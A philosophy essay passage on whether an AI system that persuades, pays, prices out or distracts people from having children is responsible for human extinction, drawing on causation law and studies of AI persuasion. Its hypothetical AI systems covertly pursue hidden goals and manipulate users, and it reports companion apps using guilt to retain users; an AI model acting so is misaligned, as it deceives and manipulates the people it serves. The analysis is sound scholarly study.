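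The third objection is that the causal route is fragile. Omar might have seen a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Fred Dretske and others argue that an agent must cause an outcome more robustly than that to count as doing it. Blomberg answers with a murderer who uses absurdly complicated contraptions, any part of which could have failed. He also uses Alfred Mele's story of Diana, a supremely intelligent being who assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom because she has worked out that the resulting person will decide, thirty years later, to do something she wants done. The slightest difference in the world would have ruined her plan, but she knew there would be no such difference. Blomberg concludes that foresight is what matters, and that robustness matters mainly because it usually makes foresight possible.

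Diana is uncomfortably similar to an AI system with a long-range plan for the birth rate. But her story is less persuasive than Testimony, because many people doubt that someone she designed for the purpose is free. Blomberg acknowledges this doubt and uses Diana only to show that an agent can be responsible for what happens at the end of a fragile chain.

Finally, the autonomy doctrine may be a good rule, and Blomberg is willing to accept it as legal policy. Courts look at events from outside and after the fact, so they can't easily establish what Stringer foresaw when he told Omar the truth. Threats and lies are better evidence of bad intent. But Blomberg denies that any of this affects how blameworthy Stringer is. The practical case for the rule is also weaker for some machines than for Stringer, because a system that forecasts people's decisions may keep a record of its forecasts.

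Blomberg's replies are good, but they don't quite deal with one feature of Testimony. Omar had a strong claim to know how the person he loved had died. Somebody who told him out of kindness would have spoken the same words and done nothing wrong. Persuasion could be like this. A doctor may tell a couple about a serious hereditary illness because she hopes they will not have children, and they are entitled to the information whatever she hopes. If the climate system tells people only what they need to know, we can condemn its purpose and still hesitate to say it should have withheld the information.

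### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

In a further variation, *Deception*, Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone was the murderer. Most people will readily blame Stringer for what Omar then does. Blomberg rejects the explanation that the lie reduces Omar's blame and so leaves more for Stringer. That explanation relies on what he calls the "pie model", on which there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. If the model were correct, ten men who beat somebody to death would each bear a tenth of the blame, and each would bear less if more people joined in.

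In some cases, German criminal law does not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided among the people involved. Blomberg notes that a German court could convict both Omar and Stringer in Deception as perpetrators of the same murder, under a doctrine called "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator".

This answers the complaint that blaming the shaper treats the choosers as mere tools. A couple in Payment can be fully responsible for their decision while the system is fully responsible for bringing it about. "Transfer" is therefore a misleading word, because it implies that the choosers lose the responsibility the shaper gains. By the same reasoning, the choosers' responsibility does not reduce the shaper's.

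Compensation is different because the loss is limited, and whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe. People who owe damages for the same injury can therefore sensibly argue about their shares. That may be one reason it seems so natural to divide responsibility like a pie even when the question is about blame.

Blomberg bases each agent's blame on that agent's own attitudes, so agents who are equally responsible for an outcome may not be equally to blame for it. If Omar kills with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality. In Payment, the system wants humanity to end, but the couples may want only an easier life, so they may be less to blame than the system.

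### When the chooser does nothing wrong

Unlike Omar, who commits murder, a couple who decide against having children wrong nobody. Blomberg's main thesis, that one person can be blameworthy for another's wrongdoing, therefore does not apply directly to any of the seven cases. The critic cannot appeal to complicity either, because the choosers do no wrong in which the shaper could be complicit.

The autonomy doctrine does not ordinarily let an instigator go free. Someone who hires a killer may not count as causing the death, but he is guilty as an accomplice. As du Bois-Pedain explains, Williams's theory uses complicity to make up for the missing causal link. According to the CCRC's summary, Bosque committed no crime when he injected himself, so Kennedy could not have been an accomplice to one. The same reasoning strengthens the shapers' legal defence. On this view, they do not cause the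 end of births, and nobody commits an offence that they could be helping with.

Legislators can close such a gap by creating a separate offence. Williams points out that a person who supplies the means for someone's suicide escapes a murder charge but is guilty of the statutory offence of assisting it. A legislature could likewise write an offence to prohibit Payment, even if philosophers still disagreed about causation.

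Blomberg's principle also still applies in a reduced form. It covers outcomes as well as other people's actions, so a shaper who intends and foresees the end of births can be responsible for it even if every chooser is innocent. Whether the shaper is *blameworthy* then depends on whether it was wrong to aim at that outcome. Stringer's aim was wrong because killing Mouzone is wrong, but it is less obvious whether the shaper's aim in Persuasion is wrong.

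A better comparison is with someone who leads people to a loss that is partly their own. Courts have decided several such cases, all involving deaths.

Michelle Carter encouraged a young man by text message and telephone to take his own life. The trial judge found that her encouragement and her failure to act had overpowered his will to live and caused his death, according to Justia's *Commonwealth v. Carter*. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts affirmed her conviction for involuntary manslaughter. The conviction does not conflict with the autonomy doctrine, because if his decision was not free, it could not break the causal link between her conduct and his death. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against a system that wore people down, but not against one that persuaded them and left their judgement intact.

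An English case, *Field*, goes further. A man who stood to inherit from an older friend secretly drugged him for months to make him doubt his own mind, and later encouraged him to drink himself to death. The judge told the jury they could find that the drink the man gave caused the death, unless the friend knew it was meant to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. By that reasoning, the people in Persuasion would not have made an informed choice if the climate system had hidden its aim of having no humans left, even if everything it told them was true.

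Du Bois-Pedain thinks the conviction was right but the reasoning was wrong. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, and his friend's secret did not change that. She prefers an approach from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who asked how predictable a reaction was and how strong a push it took to produce it. If only a very strong push could have moved someone, his decision belongs partly to whoever pushed him. If a slight push was enough, the decision mostly reflects his own character, unless the other person deliberately exploited a weakness.

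Du Bois-Pedain's clearest example is *Wallace*. A woman attacked her former partner with acid, and his injuries left him in constant pain. He waited until doctors had ruled out any improvement, then obtained lawful euthanasia in Belgium. His decision was informed and carefully considered, so under Hart and Honoré's formula it seems to have broken the causal link between the attack and his death. Du Bois-Pedain holds that it plainly did not, because only the ruin of his life would have led him to choose euthanasia. The Court of Appeal allowed the murder charge to go to a jury, but the jury convicted the attacker only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

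Feinberg's approach would distinguish between couples in Payment even if they signed the same contract. Suppose Maria and Tom have wanted a family for years and give it up because the income will lift them out of poverty. It took a great deal to change their minds, and the system has a large part in their decision. Their neighbours never much wanted children and treat the money as a windfall, so the offer explains very little of their decision not to have them. A system that set each payment at the lowest figure a particular couple would accept would be exploiting what it knew about them, even though it might seem to be pushing gently.

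Intention matters in this account too. English lawyers have a saying that intended consequences are never too remote, and du Bois-Pedain defends it by arguing that someone who aims at a prohibited result already has sufficient reason not to act. She restricts the argument to results that are criminal to bring about. Ending births is not a crime, so anyone making a moral version of her argument would first have to show that nobody should aim to end births.

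### Chatbots and cigarettes

Families have begun to raise the same questions in lawsuits against AI companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California and alleged that its chatbot ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer that November, the company denied that the chatbot had caused his death and attributed any harm to his misuse of it. In May 2025 a court had refused to dismiss most of a similar suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used Character.AI's companion chatbots. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, which left causation undecided.

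Like the defence in Kennedy, OpenAI's answer attributes the result to what the user did. But the Lords said "never" only about fully informed and responsible adults, and a 16-year-old is not one. These suits are therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat the customers in Companions, who are adults and know what they are buying.

Tobacco is a closer precedent for Companions. In 1989 Williams complained that American civil courts had "transgressed the bounds of reason" by awarding damages to smokers for their addiction. He was applying the autonomy doctrine consistently, since the smokers had chosen to smoke. His complaint looks weaker today. People can choose each cigarette without choosing to become dependent. Something similar may be true of a man who chooses his AI companion every evening for twenty years and never decides against having a family.

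### Consent is a different matter

A free choice can help a shaper in two ways that are easy to confuse. It might break the causal link, as Hart and Honoré claimed and Blomberg denies. Or it might amount to consent, which removes the chooser's own ground for complaint but leaves the causal link intact. A surgeon who takes a kidney from a willing donor has caused him to lose it, but he has no ground for complaint because he agreed to it.

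Blomberg's argument affects only the claim about causation. If it succeeds, the system in Payment is responsible for the end of births, but a couple who signed with full knowledge still cannot complain about their own childlessness. Their consent does not, however, extend to other people's contracts or cover people who signed nothing.

### How people assign the blame

Experiments suggest that Hart and Honoré described ordinary thinking fairly well. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that experimental psychology supports the importance they gave to choice and abnormality in judgements about causes. As with the carts and rocks, this is evidence about how people think and doesn't show that they are right.

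Guy Grinfeld and colleagues found in 2020 that people judge an agent more causally responsible when his action leads more robustly to the result. Blomberg objects that their experiments did not separate robustness from foresight, so participants may have been responding to what the agent could predict.

If choice matters to ordinary judgements in the way Summers argues, people would probably see a couple's decision as their own if they had weighed an honest offer, even one from a system whose goal was to make them the last generation. People might well judge the case differently if the couple's wish for children had faded over years of conversation with a system that was trying to weaken it.

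## Persuasion, substitutes, payments and prices

How far a couple's decision is their own depends partly on how the shaper influenced it. The most useful classification of the methods comes from the philosophers Hickey, Rieder and Earl. In *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* (2016), they argued that governments should deliberately lower fertility to limit global warming, and they ranked the ways of doing so by the risk of coercion.

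Choice enhancement is the least coercive approach. It gives people, especially poor women, the schooling, health care and contraception that let them have the number of children they want, which tends to lower birth rates. Preference adjustment tries to change the number they want, through means such as soap operas, posters and school assemblies. Incentivization changes what a child costs, by paying people who have fewer or charging people who have more. Coercion, such as forced sterilisation, is at the other extreme, and Hickey and colleagues do not defend it.

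The seven test cases fit this scale only roughly. Sterilant is coercion, Persuasion is preference adjustment, Payment is an incentive, and Withdrawal is the reverse of choice enhancement. Price makes children more expensive without offering anyone anything, and the firm in Companions isn't trying to affect births.

### The case for smaller families

Hickey and colleagues think that choice enhancement alone would be too slow. Schooling and health care take decades to lower birth rates, and they would lower them most in poor countries, where each person emits little. Going further could reduce emissions substantially. They cite an estimate that if women had an average of half a child fewer than in the United Nations' medium projection, yearly emissions in 2100 would be 5.1 billion tons of carbon lower. Humanity emitted 9.9 billion tons in 2013.

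Critics say that anything beyond choice enhancement violates people's right to decide how many children to have. Defenders reply that this right has never included freedom from all influence. Governments already try to change what people eat and whether they smoke.

A more specific complaint is that celebrity endorsements and touching stories are manipulative because they influence people without making them think. Hickey and colleagues answer that campaigns need not be covert or false. They add that families, religions and tax codes already shape people's wish for children by pushing them towards parenthood, so a push the other way might even leave them freer. Earl said in a 2017 podcast interview, World Population Balance's *Small Family Campaigns and Incentives*, that critics seem to imagine people making reproductive choices without outside influence.

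One worry about incentives is undue inducement, an offer so large that it overwhelms someone's judgement. The three philosophers reply that having fewer children does not generally make people worse off, and that the money compensates many of the people who are made worse off. They argue that the seriousness of climate change justifies the incentives even if some people still lose out. Their slogan is "carrots for the poor, sticks for the rich", because a charge that a rich family would hardly notice could leave a poor one with no real choice.

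### From fewer children to none

Most of Hickey and colleagues' arguments would not help defend the climate system in Persuasion, even though its goal is nearly the same as theirs, because they depend on births continuing. Hickey and colleagues concede in a footnote that if having children had no bearing on problems like climate change, it might be wrong to use even the modest methods they propose. These methods are justified by the harm they avert, much of which would fall on future generations. Ending births would prevent that harm only by preventing those generations from existing.

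The amount of pressure differs too. They discuss lowering American fertility from 1.9 to 1.4 children per woman, and hope that charges would make very rich parents reconsider a third or fourth child, though they do not expect the charges to deter such parents from having a second. Ending births would require getting everyone to forgo even a first child.

The point about existing pressures also has a limit. If society pushes people towards parenthood, a campaign against it may restore the balance. But once most people have stopped having children, social pressure will mostly be against parenthood, and the same reasoning would support a campaign in favour of it. The research on happiness doesn't help the climate system's case much either, because it compares people with more and fewer children in societies where plenty of others have them, while Scheffler's worry was about a society where nobody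 has children.

A critic could say that the philosophers' own plan slowly leads to extinction. With replacement at 2.1, a fertility rate of 1.4 makes each generation a third smaller than the last. But at that rate, eight billion people would take about 56 generations to fall to one, and a policy for a climate emergency could end long before then.

### Argument and manipulation

Persuasion changes a decision by changing what people believe or how much some consideration matters to them. Manipulation makes a decision less voluntary in a way that advice doesn't, but it can be hard to tell which has happened.

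Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), distinguished rational persuasion from manipulation by how each engages the listener's reasoning. Rational persuasion has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises secrecy instead, and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them.

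Suppose the climate system tells people only true and relevant things about raising a child on a warming planet, but never mentions that its goal is for there to be no more humans. This is manipulation on the secrecy definition. On DeepMind's definitions, it is neither rational persuasion, because the goal is hidden, nor manipulation, because nothing the system says bypasses anyone's reasoning.

If the system announces its aim and sticks to good arguments, both definitions seem to clear it. D'Alessandro doubts that this settles much when the persuader is far more capable than its audience. Philosophers often hold that manipulation works by deception or pressure. A superhumanly persuasive system could presumably persuade people without deception, and pressure varies so much in kind and degree that nobody can say exactly how much is too much. He finds it hard to draw a principled line between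 manipulation and honest argument backed by great rhetorical skill and close knowledge of the listener.

### How far AI systems can move people

Several large experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade people, usually about politics and never about parenthood. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained.

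When instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence, one of the most persuasive models made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, so that would be roughly one claim every 20 seconds, too fast for anyone to scrutinise them. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A system could therefore defeat people's reasoning while appearing to appeal to it, without deliberately lying.

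A later experiment suggests that AI's advantage comes mostly from writing more and faster. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. An AI system made to write as briefly and slowly as a person only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

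Deliberate manipulation may add less to persuasion than one would expect. Akbulut and colleagues gave two versions of a model the same hidden goal, but told one to use tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear and the other not to deceive anyone. On public policy, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, yet the versions' effects on what people believed or did were not detectably different. On finance and health, the version told to use the tactics did better on some measures. So it isn't safe to assume that a system which talked everyone out of having children must have manipulated them.

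Changing people's opinions is also easier than changing how they live. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a short conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely on average to sign a real petition in one study, and 19.7 points more likely in a second. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause. Nobody has tested whether decisions about parenthood work the same way, but if they do, a system would have the most effect on people who already had doubts about having children. Signing a petition takes only a minute, though, and the researchers caution that the results may differ for more demanding behaviour.

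Covert persuasion in everyday use looks much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in their daily lives. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The chatbot had a chance to make its argument in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it. Even so, people rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

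The climate system would have more opportunities than that, since having children is relevant to conversations about love, money, work and where to live, and it would have decades to use them. But Velez and colleagues found that people whose habits exposed them to more of the hidden arguments were no more persuaded than the rest, so repetition alone might not achieve much.

### Soap operas in Brazil

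The best evidence that media can change births, as well as opinions, comes from television. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea 2012) studied Brazil, where soap operas showed families much smaller than real ones. The network Globo made nearly all of these soap operas, and its signal reached different areas in different years. A comparison of these areas in census data from 1970 to 1991 found that women who could receive Globo had fewer children and were about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. Parents also named children after characters, which suggests that the stories had an effect, and not just access to television.

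The effect was strongest among poorer women and among women in the middle and later part of their childbearing years, as one would expect if women who already had children were deciding to stop. That is quite different from persuading people never to have children, and a 5% fall is far from a fall to zero.

Globo did not need to deceive viewers for this to happen. Its programmes made small families look normal and attractive, and viewers drew their own conclusions or absorbed the idea. This is hard to call manipulation under DeepMind's definition, because a story can move people without being meant to circumvent their reasoning. Producers elsewhere did intend to influence viewers. Hickey and colleagues mention *Hum Log*, an Indian drama with messages about family size that drew between 60% and 90% of the viewing audience. They regard such programmes as nudges, which make a choice more likely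 by triggering automatic thought processes but leave people free to choose otherwise. Viewers can switch off a drama or argue with its message. They would find it harder to stay detached from stories that an AI system wrote for each of them and revised according to their reactions.

### Companions and other substitutes

A substitute gives people something else they enjoy, so they would have to give up more to become parents. It can change their decision without anyone making a claim about children. Big Think's *How the pursuit of pleasure could doom all intelligent life* extends this idea into a theory of extinction. On this theory, humans evolved to get strong emotional rewards from sex, romance and caring for the young, but they keep inventing ways to get those rewards without having children, from contraception and pets to streaming services and AI chatbots. No single invention would be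 decisive, but together they could make life without children satisfying and lead to a "blissful" end. The theory resembles the Companions case, but the article gives no evidence that using these things causes people to have fewer children.

No causal study seems to have tested whether AI companions reduce partnerships or births. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial was also too short to learn anything about marriages.

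Older technology shows that intuition is an unreliable guide to what will change birth rates. Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2019), in *Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?*, found that fast internet access raised births among highly educated German women aged 25 and over, apparently because it let more of them work from home or part-time. One might have predicted the opposite, since the internet also brought endless entertainment into the home.

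Elon Musk made a similar prediction in 2025, after his company xAI had begun selling animated AI companions. He said, without offering evidence, that AI would counter-intuitively increase the birth rate. He added that xAI would program it that way. A firm that can design companions to encourage parenthood can presumably also design them to discourage it. Anyone who objects to the climate system's campaign because they think machines should not steer people's decisions about children has the same reason to object to Musk's plan, although Musk, unlike the system, announced his.

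A person can like a substitute and still choose it voluntarily. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished addicts who are content with their craving from those who wish they did not have it but give in anyway. Similarly, a customer who is glad to spend her evenings with a companion is choosing to do so, but one who keeps resolving to meet people and failing is choosing much less freely.

The product's design can push people from one condition to the other. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the apps used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A companion that acted hurt whenever its user mentioned a date would be doing more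 than competing with human partners. The firm in Companions can fairly say that it merely offers an alternative only if it lets people leave.

### Offers, threats and baselines

Payments change a decision by changing what each option is worth. An honest offer normally adds to a person's options, while a threat makes one of them worse, which is why threats are the standard example of coercion. Whether a proposal makes an option worse depends on what it is compared with. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick compared a proposal with what would happen in the normal and morally expected course of events. He imagined a master who beats his slave every day and proposes not to beat him tomorrow if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick thought that when the normal and morally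 expected courses of events differ, we should use the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer the morally expected one, in which he is not beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, argued that the baseline is always moral. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave him worse off than he has a right to be and he has no reasonable alternative to accepting it.

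Payment can be set up in two ways. In the first, people have jobs and homes, and the system offers the childless an extra £30,000 a year. Couples who refuse carry on as before, so this is an offer on any theory. In the second, machines do nearly all the work, the system controls what they produce, and the £30,000 is all that anyone has to live on. The contract could be identical, but a couple who have a child now lose their livelihood. If people have a right to a living from an economy that no longer needs their labour, the system is threatening to take that living away from parents.

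Hickey and colleagues use a psychological baseline from the bioethicist Robert Veatch. On this view, an incentive is positive if it makes people better off than they believe they are entitled to be, and negative if it makes them worse off than that. In Payment, most people would feel entitled to the income after receiving it regularly for ten years, so the reward for staying childless would have become a penalty for having children, even though the terms hadn't changed. Hickey and colleagues acknowledge that people's beliefs about what they are due may be unreasonable, and that the distinction therefore doesn't show which incentives are coercive. Wertheimer's account is better in this respect because its baseline is what people are really owed.

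An offer that isn't a threat can still be objectionable if its size leads people to act against their own interests. It is hard to prove that the system in Payment does this, for the same reason that it was hard to show that childless people had been harmed. The objection is most plausible for a young man who signs at 20 because £30,000 a year seems a fortune, before he has thought about having children. It is weaker if he can cancel at 30 and keep what he has received. If he would have to repay ten years' income, or £300,000, the repayment clause would by then do more than the offer to keep him childless.

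### What payments have done to births

Paying people not to have children has a poor record on consent. According to Hickey and colleagues, India in the 1960s rewarded intermediaries for recruiting people who agreed to be sterilised or to delay having children, and gave the recruits cash, clothing and electronics. Many recruits could not read, and thousands were sterilised without informed consent. China rewarded local officials for keeping births down, which contributed to forced abortions. Singapore mostly used charges. In the 1970s it raised hospital fees with each additional child and withdrew maternity leave and tax relief from larger families. Fertility fell, but poor mothers and their children bore the burden.

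The abuses were more likely for two reasons that don't apply to Payment. Officials and recruiters earned more by getting other people to comply, so they had a reason to lie or bully. Sterilisation is also usually permanent, so a decision made when someone briefly needed money could affect the rest of their life. The three philosophers propose paying would-be parents directly for things like attending a family-planning class or collecting a contraceptive prescription. They cite a review of eight more recent programmes that found such incentives effective in different cultures.

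Payments can also raise fertility. In *Subsidizing the Stork*, Kevin Milligan (2005) estimated that a Quebec scheme that paid parents up to 8,000 Canadian dollars after a birth raised fertility by 12% on average, and by 25% among families eligible for the largest sums. Singapore has paid parents a Baby Bonus since 2001, but its fertility rate is below one child per woman. This suggests that money cannot easily reverse a decline, although fertility might have been even lower without the bonus.

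No real programme has come close to getting everyone to accept, as eventually happens in Payment. Money mostly affects people who are undecided, and some people want a child more than they want any ordinary sum. If even those people all signed, it would be reasonable to suspect that refusing had become very difficult, even if the contract was honest.

### When nobody can afford a family

In Price, the system takes away an option that most couples had by making it too expensive for them. It doesn't try to change what people want, and it doesn't offer them anything.

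High housing costs reduce births among people who don't own homes. Lisa Dettling and Melissa Kearney (2014), in *House Prices and Birth Rates*, estimated that a $10,000 rise in American house prices lowered births by 2.4% among non-owners and raised them by 5% among owners, who were now richer. In Price, the increase among owners disappears because hardly anyone still owns a home. Benjamin Couillard (2025), in *Build, Baby, Build*, used a model of the American housing market to estimate that rising housing costs since 1990 explain about half of the fall in fertility between the 2000s and the 2010s.

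The cleanest evidence comes from Brazil, where some people join groups that save together for homes and draw lots to decide who gets the money first. *Housing and Fertility* (Bernardus van Doornik and colleagues, 2024) found that getting a home raised the chance of having a child by 3.8% on average and by 32% for people aged 20 to 25, but made no difference for people over 40. A system that kept homes from young couples for twenty years would therefore do most of its damage in that time, even if it later released every home. None of these studies shows that births would fall to zero if homes became unaffordable.

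Philosophers give opposite answers to the separate question of whether the couples in Price are forced. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that limited options make a choice involuntary only if the people who limited them had no right to do so. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all rank one another as partners in the same order. The most popular pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick held that the last two still choose voluntarily, because everyone before them acted within their rights. By that reasoning, the couples in Price give up on children voluntarily if the system had a right to buy the houses and keep them.

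Serena Olsaretti argued in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, regardless of who is to blame for the lack of one. In one of her examples, a woman is free to leave a city in the middle of a desert but would die if she tried, so she does not stay voluntarily. In another, a woman cannot leave her city because an electric fence surrounds it, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants there and no wish to leave.

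Olsaretti's account fits Price better because it explains why neighbouring couples can be in different positions. A couple who long for a child but see no decent way to raise one are like the woman in the desert, while neighbours who never wanted children are like the woman behind the fence. Nozick's view awkwardly implies that a court ruling on the system's title to the land can change whether the first couple are involuntarily childless, even if nothing else in their lives has changed. Olsaretti's account leaves open what counts as acceptable. One rented room may be acceptable for a couple with a baby and a secure lease, but not for a couple whose landlord can evict them next month.

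### D'Alessandro's argument

D'Alessandro considers an AI system that might use several of these methods for moral reasons. Its designers have given it a form of deontology, a family of moral theories on which people have duties that don't depend mainly on good results. Many deontologists think that an act which harms someone is impermissible unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing pain is harming and causing pleasure is benefiting, then having a child is permissible only if the pleasures can be expected to exceed the pains by a very wide margin. Someone who accepts all this and doubts that most lives meet the standard must conclude that having children is wrong. This argument requires only that most lives are not overwhelmingly good, which is a weaker claim than the one Benatar needed, that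 most lives are very bad.

A system that reached this conclusion would not necessarily kill anyone. Deontologists usually hold that an agent should not act wrongly, even to prevent others from doing worse. Still, it would be strange for the system to think procreation seriously wrong and not care at all whether people went on doing it. So it would look for permissible ways to reduce births.

Persuasion is the obvious choice. D'Alessandro thinks that on any moral view, an agent may argue sincerely for what it believes. He adds that the system might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else. In the footnote that inspired Price, he suggests that the system might instead make children unaffordable. He is more cautious about this method, because whether the system would consider it permissible depends on how the system understands harm and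 coercion.

D'Alessandro thinks human extinction could be terrible even if people chose to have no more children. In his scenario, a highly motivated and perhaps superhumanly convincing AI system has campaigned for that choice, and might well have used manipulation, so humanity has not reached it through calm deliberation of its own. An act of self-harm can be voluntary in some sense and still be a tragedy if a person chooses it in bad enough conditions, as with suicides under the influence of mental illness, cognitive impairment or social pressure. He thinks an extinction caused by an AI system's persuasion would plausibly share many of the features that make those deaths so bad.

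### Testing the comparison with suicide

This argument needs the system to act permissibly and people to choose under bad conditions, which are hard to combine. If the system persuades people honestly, it is less clear what was wrong with the conditions, and if it manipulates them, its rules should have forbidden that. D'Alessandro can reply that the line between persuasion and manipulation is unclear, so a rule that looks reasonable to its designers might permit methods that the rest of us would call manipulative. The experiments make this more plausible than it was when he wrote. A rule against lying would not stop a system from making 25 accurate claims in nine minutes, which might leave a listener no chance to weigh them.

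His remark about leaders raises a different problem, because if a few leaders were convinced and then coerced everyone else, most people would not have chosen extinction in any sense. Comparing their extinction to suicide would be misleading, and their situation would be closer to Sterilant.

Even when everyone does choose, bad conditions alone don't make a choice tragic. A depressed man whose friends pressure him into joining a choir has chosen in poor conditions, but if he comes to no harm, there is nothing to mourn. His suicide in such conditions would be tragic because he would lose a life that could have gone well, and the illness or pressure explains why we couldn't dismiss the loss by saying that he wanted it. People who forgo children keep their own lives, so the loss must lie elsewhere, in what living people lose when the future disappears or in the value of humanity itself. Readers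 who accept Benatar's view will say there is no loss, and the comparison with suicide doesn't prove them wrong. It does undermine the reply that an extinction can't be terrible because people agreed to it.

One of the main reasons for preventing a suicide is that the crisis often passes, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A decision against having children, by contrast, usually stays open for years. If people in Persuasion had heard the best replies and still agreed with the climate system at 40, it would be hard to compare them to someone in a crisis. But more than half of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025 had gone within a month. If the climate system's influence faded at a similar rate, the system would have to keep renewing people's conviction until they were too old to have children. They would then never have a break from its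 influence like the one in which someone in a crisis may recover and reconsider.

The comparison fits some methods better than others. It is weak in the version of Payment where couples have jobs, can read the contract and can leave when they like. In Price, a couple who give up on children may have unimpaired judgement and be assessing their situation accurately. They are more like someone who despairs because he is about to lose his home, and helping him would require doing something about the home.

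## Intention, many contributors and the passage of generations

The climate system in Persuasion and the firm in Companions could end births equally fast and leave the last people equally content. But the system's plan requires fewer people, whereas the firm would be happy for its customers to have large families as long as they kept paying. Many people think this difference matters even if those choosing whether to have children would never notice it.

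### Fewer people as a means

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, turns this thought into a principle. Under this doctrine, bringing about something bad as an end or a means is much harder to justify than bringing it about as a foreseen side effect, which can be permissible if the agent is aiming at something good enough. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill a hundred people who live nearby. Another bombs a hundred people to frighten their government into surrendering. Defenders of the doctrine think the first pilot may be justified but the second is not, even if both raids shorten the war by the same amount.

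Both pilots do harm, so the distinction between doing and allowing cannot separate them. Foot hoped that it could replace double effect in other cases. She imagined a judge who can prevent a riot that will kill five people only by framing and executing an innocent man, and the driver of a runaway trolley who can steer towards one person instead of five. Double effect explains why only the judge would act wrongly, since he needs the man's death and the driver doesn't need anyone's. Foot's explanation was that the judge would kill one person rather than let five die, while the driver will kill somebody either way. That does not cover a bystander who diverts the trolley, as in Bennett's example, since he would kill nobody by leaving it alone. (Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had defended the bystander, changed her mind 22 years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.)

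The doctrine of double effect seems to condemn the system in Persuasion and to be more lenient towards the firm, but it separates the two cases clearly only if the end of humanity is bad in itself, as Frick thinks. The system's goal is less carbon dioxide, and the absence of people is its means. Means count as intended, even if people who emitted nothing would have served its goal just as well. The system therefore intends the end of humanity, and the firm does not. However, the doctrine is about bad effects, and the children nobody conceives are not victims. The clearest victims are living people who lose the prospect of successors. Their despair contributes nothing to the system's plan, so the harm to them is a side effect in Persuasion too.

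Quinn, who defended a version of double effect, also thought it worse to use people than to remove them as obstacles. The second pilot uses his victims, since he needs them to be there and to die. The climate system's aim would have been better served if there had never been any people, so on Quinn's view that aim is somewhat less objectionable.

The doctrine doesn't justify the firm's actions either, because a foreseen harm still needs a large enough good to justify it. The first pilot could hardly have defended a hundred deaths if his target had been a toy factory, and pleasant evenings with a companion are not a large enough good to justify the harm the firm foresees.

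The firm could also come to rely on childlessness without anyone deciding to. Suppose customers who become parents usually cancel within a year, and engineers train the companion to reduce cancellations. If it learns to change the subject whenever a customer mentions children, childlessness has become a means to revenue. If the engineers never checked how the companion kept customers, it may be that nobody intended this, but once they knew, they could no longer call it a side effect.

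Thomson and T. M. Scanlon objected that intentions reflect an agent's character but usually do not affect what the agent may do. If two firms sold identical companions and the owner of one secretly hoped that humanity would die out, it would be odd for a regulator to ban only hers. This seems right about the product as it stands, but intentions also affect what an agent will do next. If births started to recover, a firm that wanted only profit might have no reason to respond, whereas the climate system would have a reason to try something else.

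### Finding out after the launch

Suppose the firm launched its companions in good faith. Five years later it learns from its own data that customers have almost stopped having children, but it keeps selling them. Each new sale is now like a sale in the original Companions case, because the firm knows what will probably follow. Its existing customers are in a different position, because the firm sold to them innocently and now only fails to warn them.

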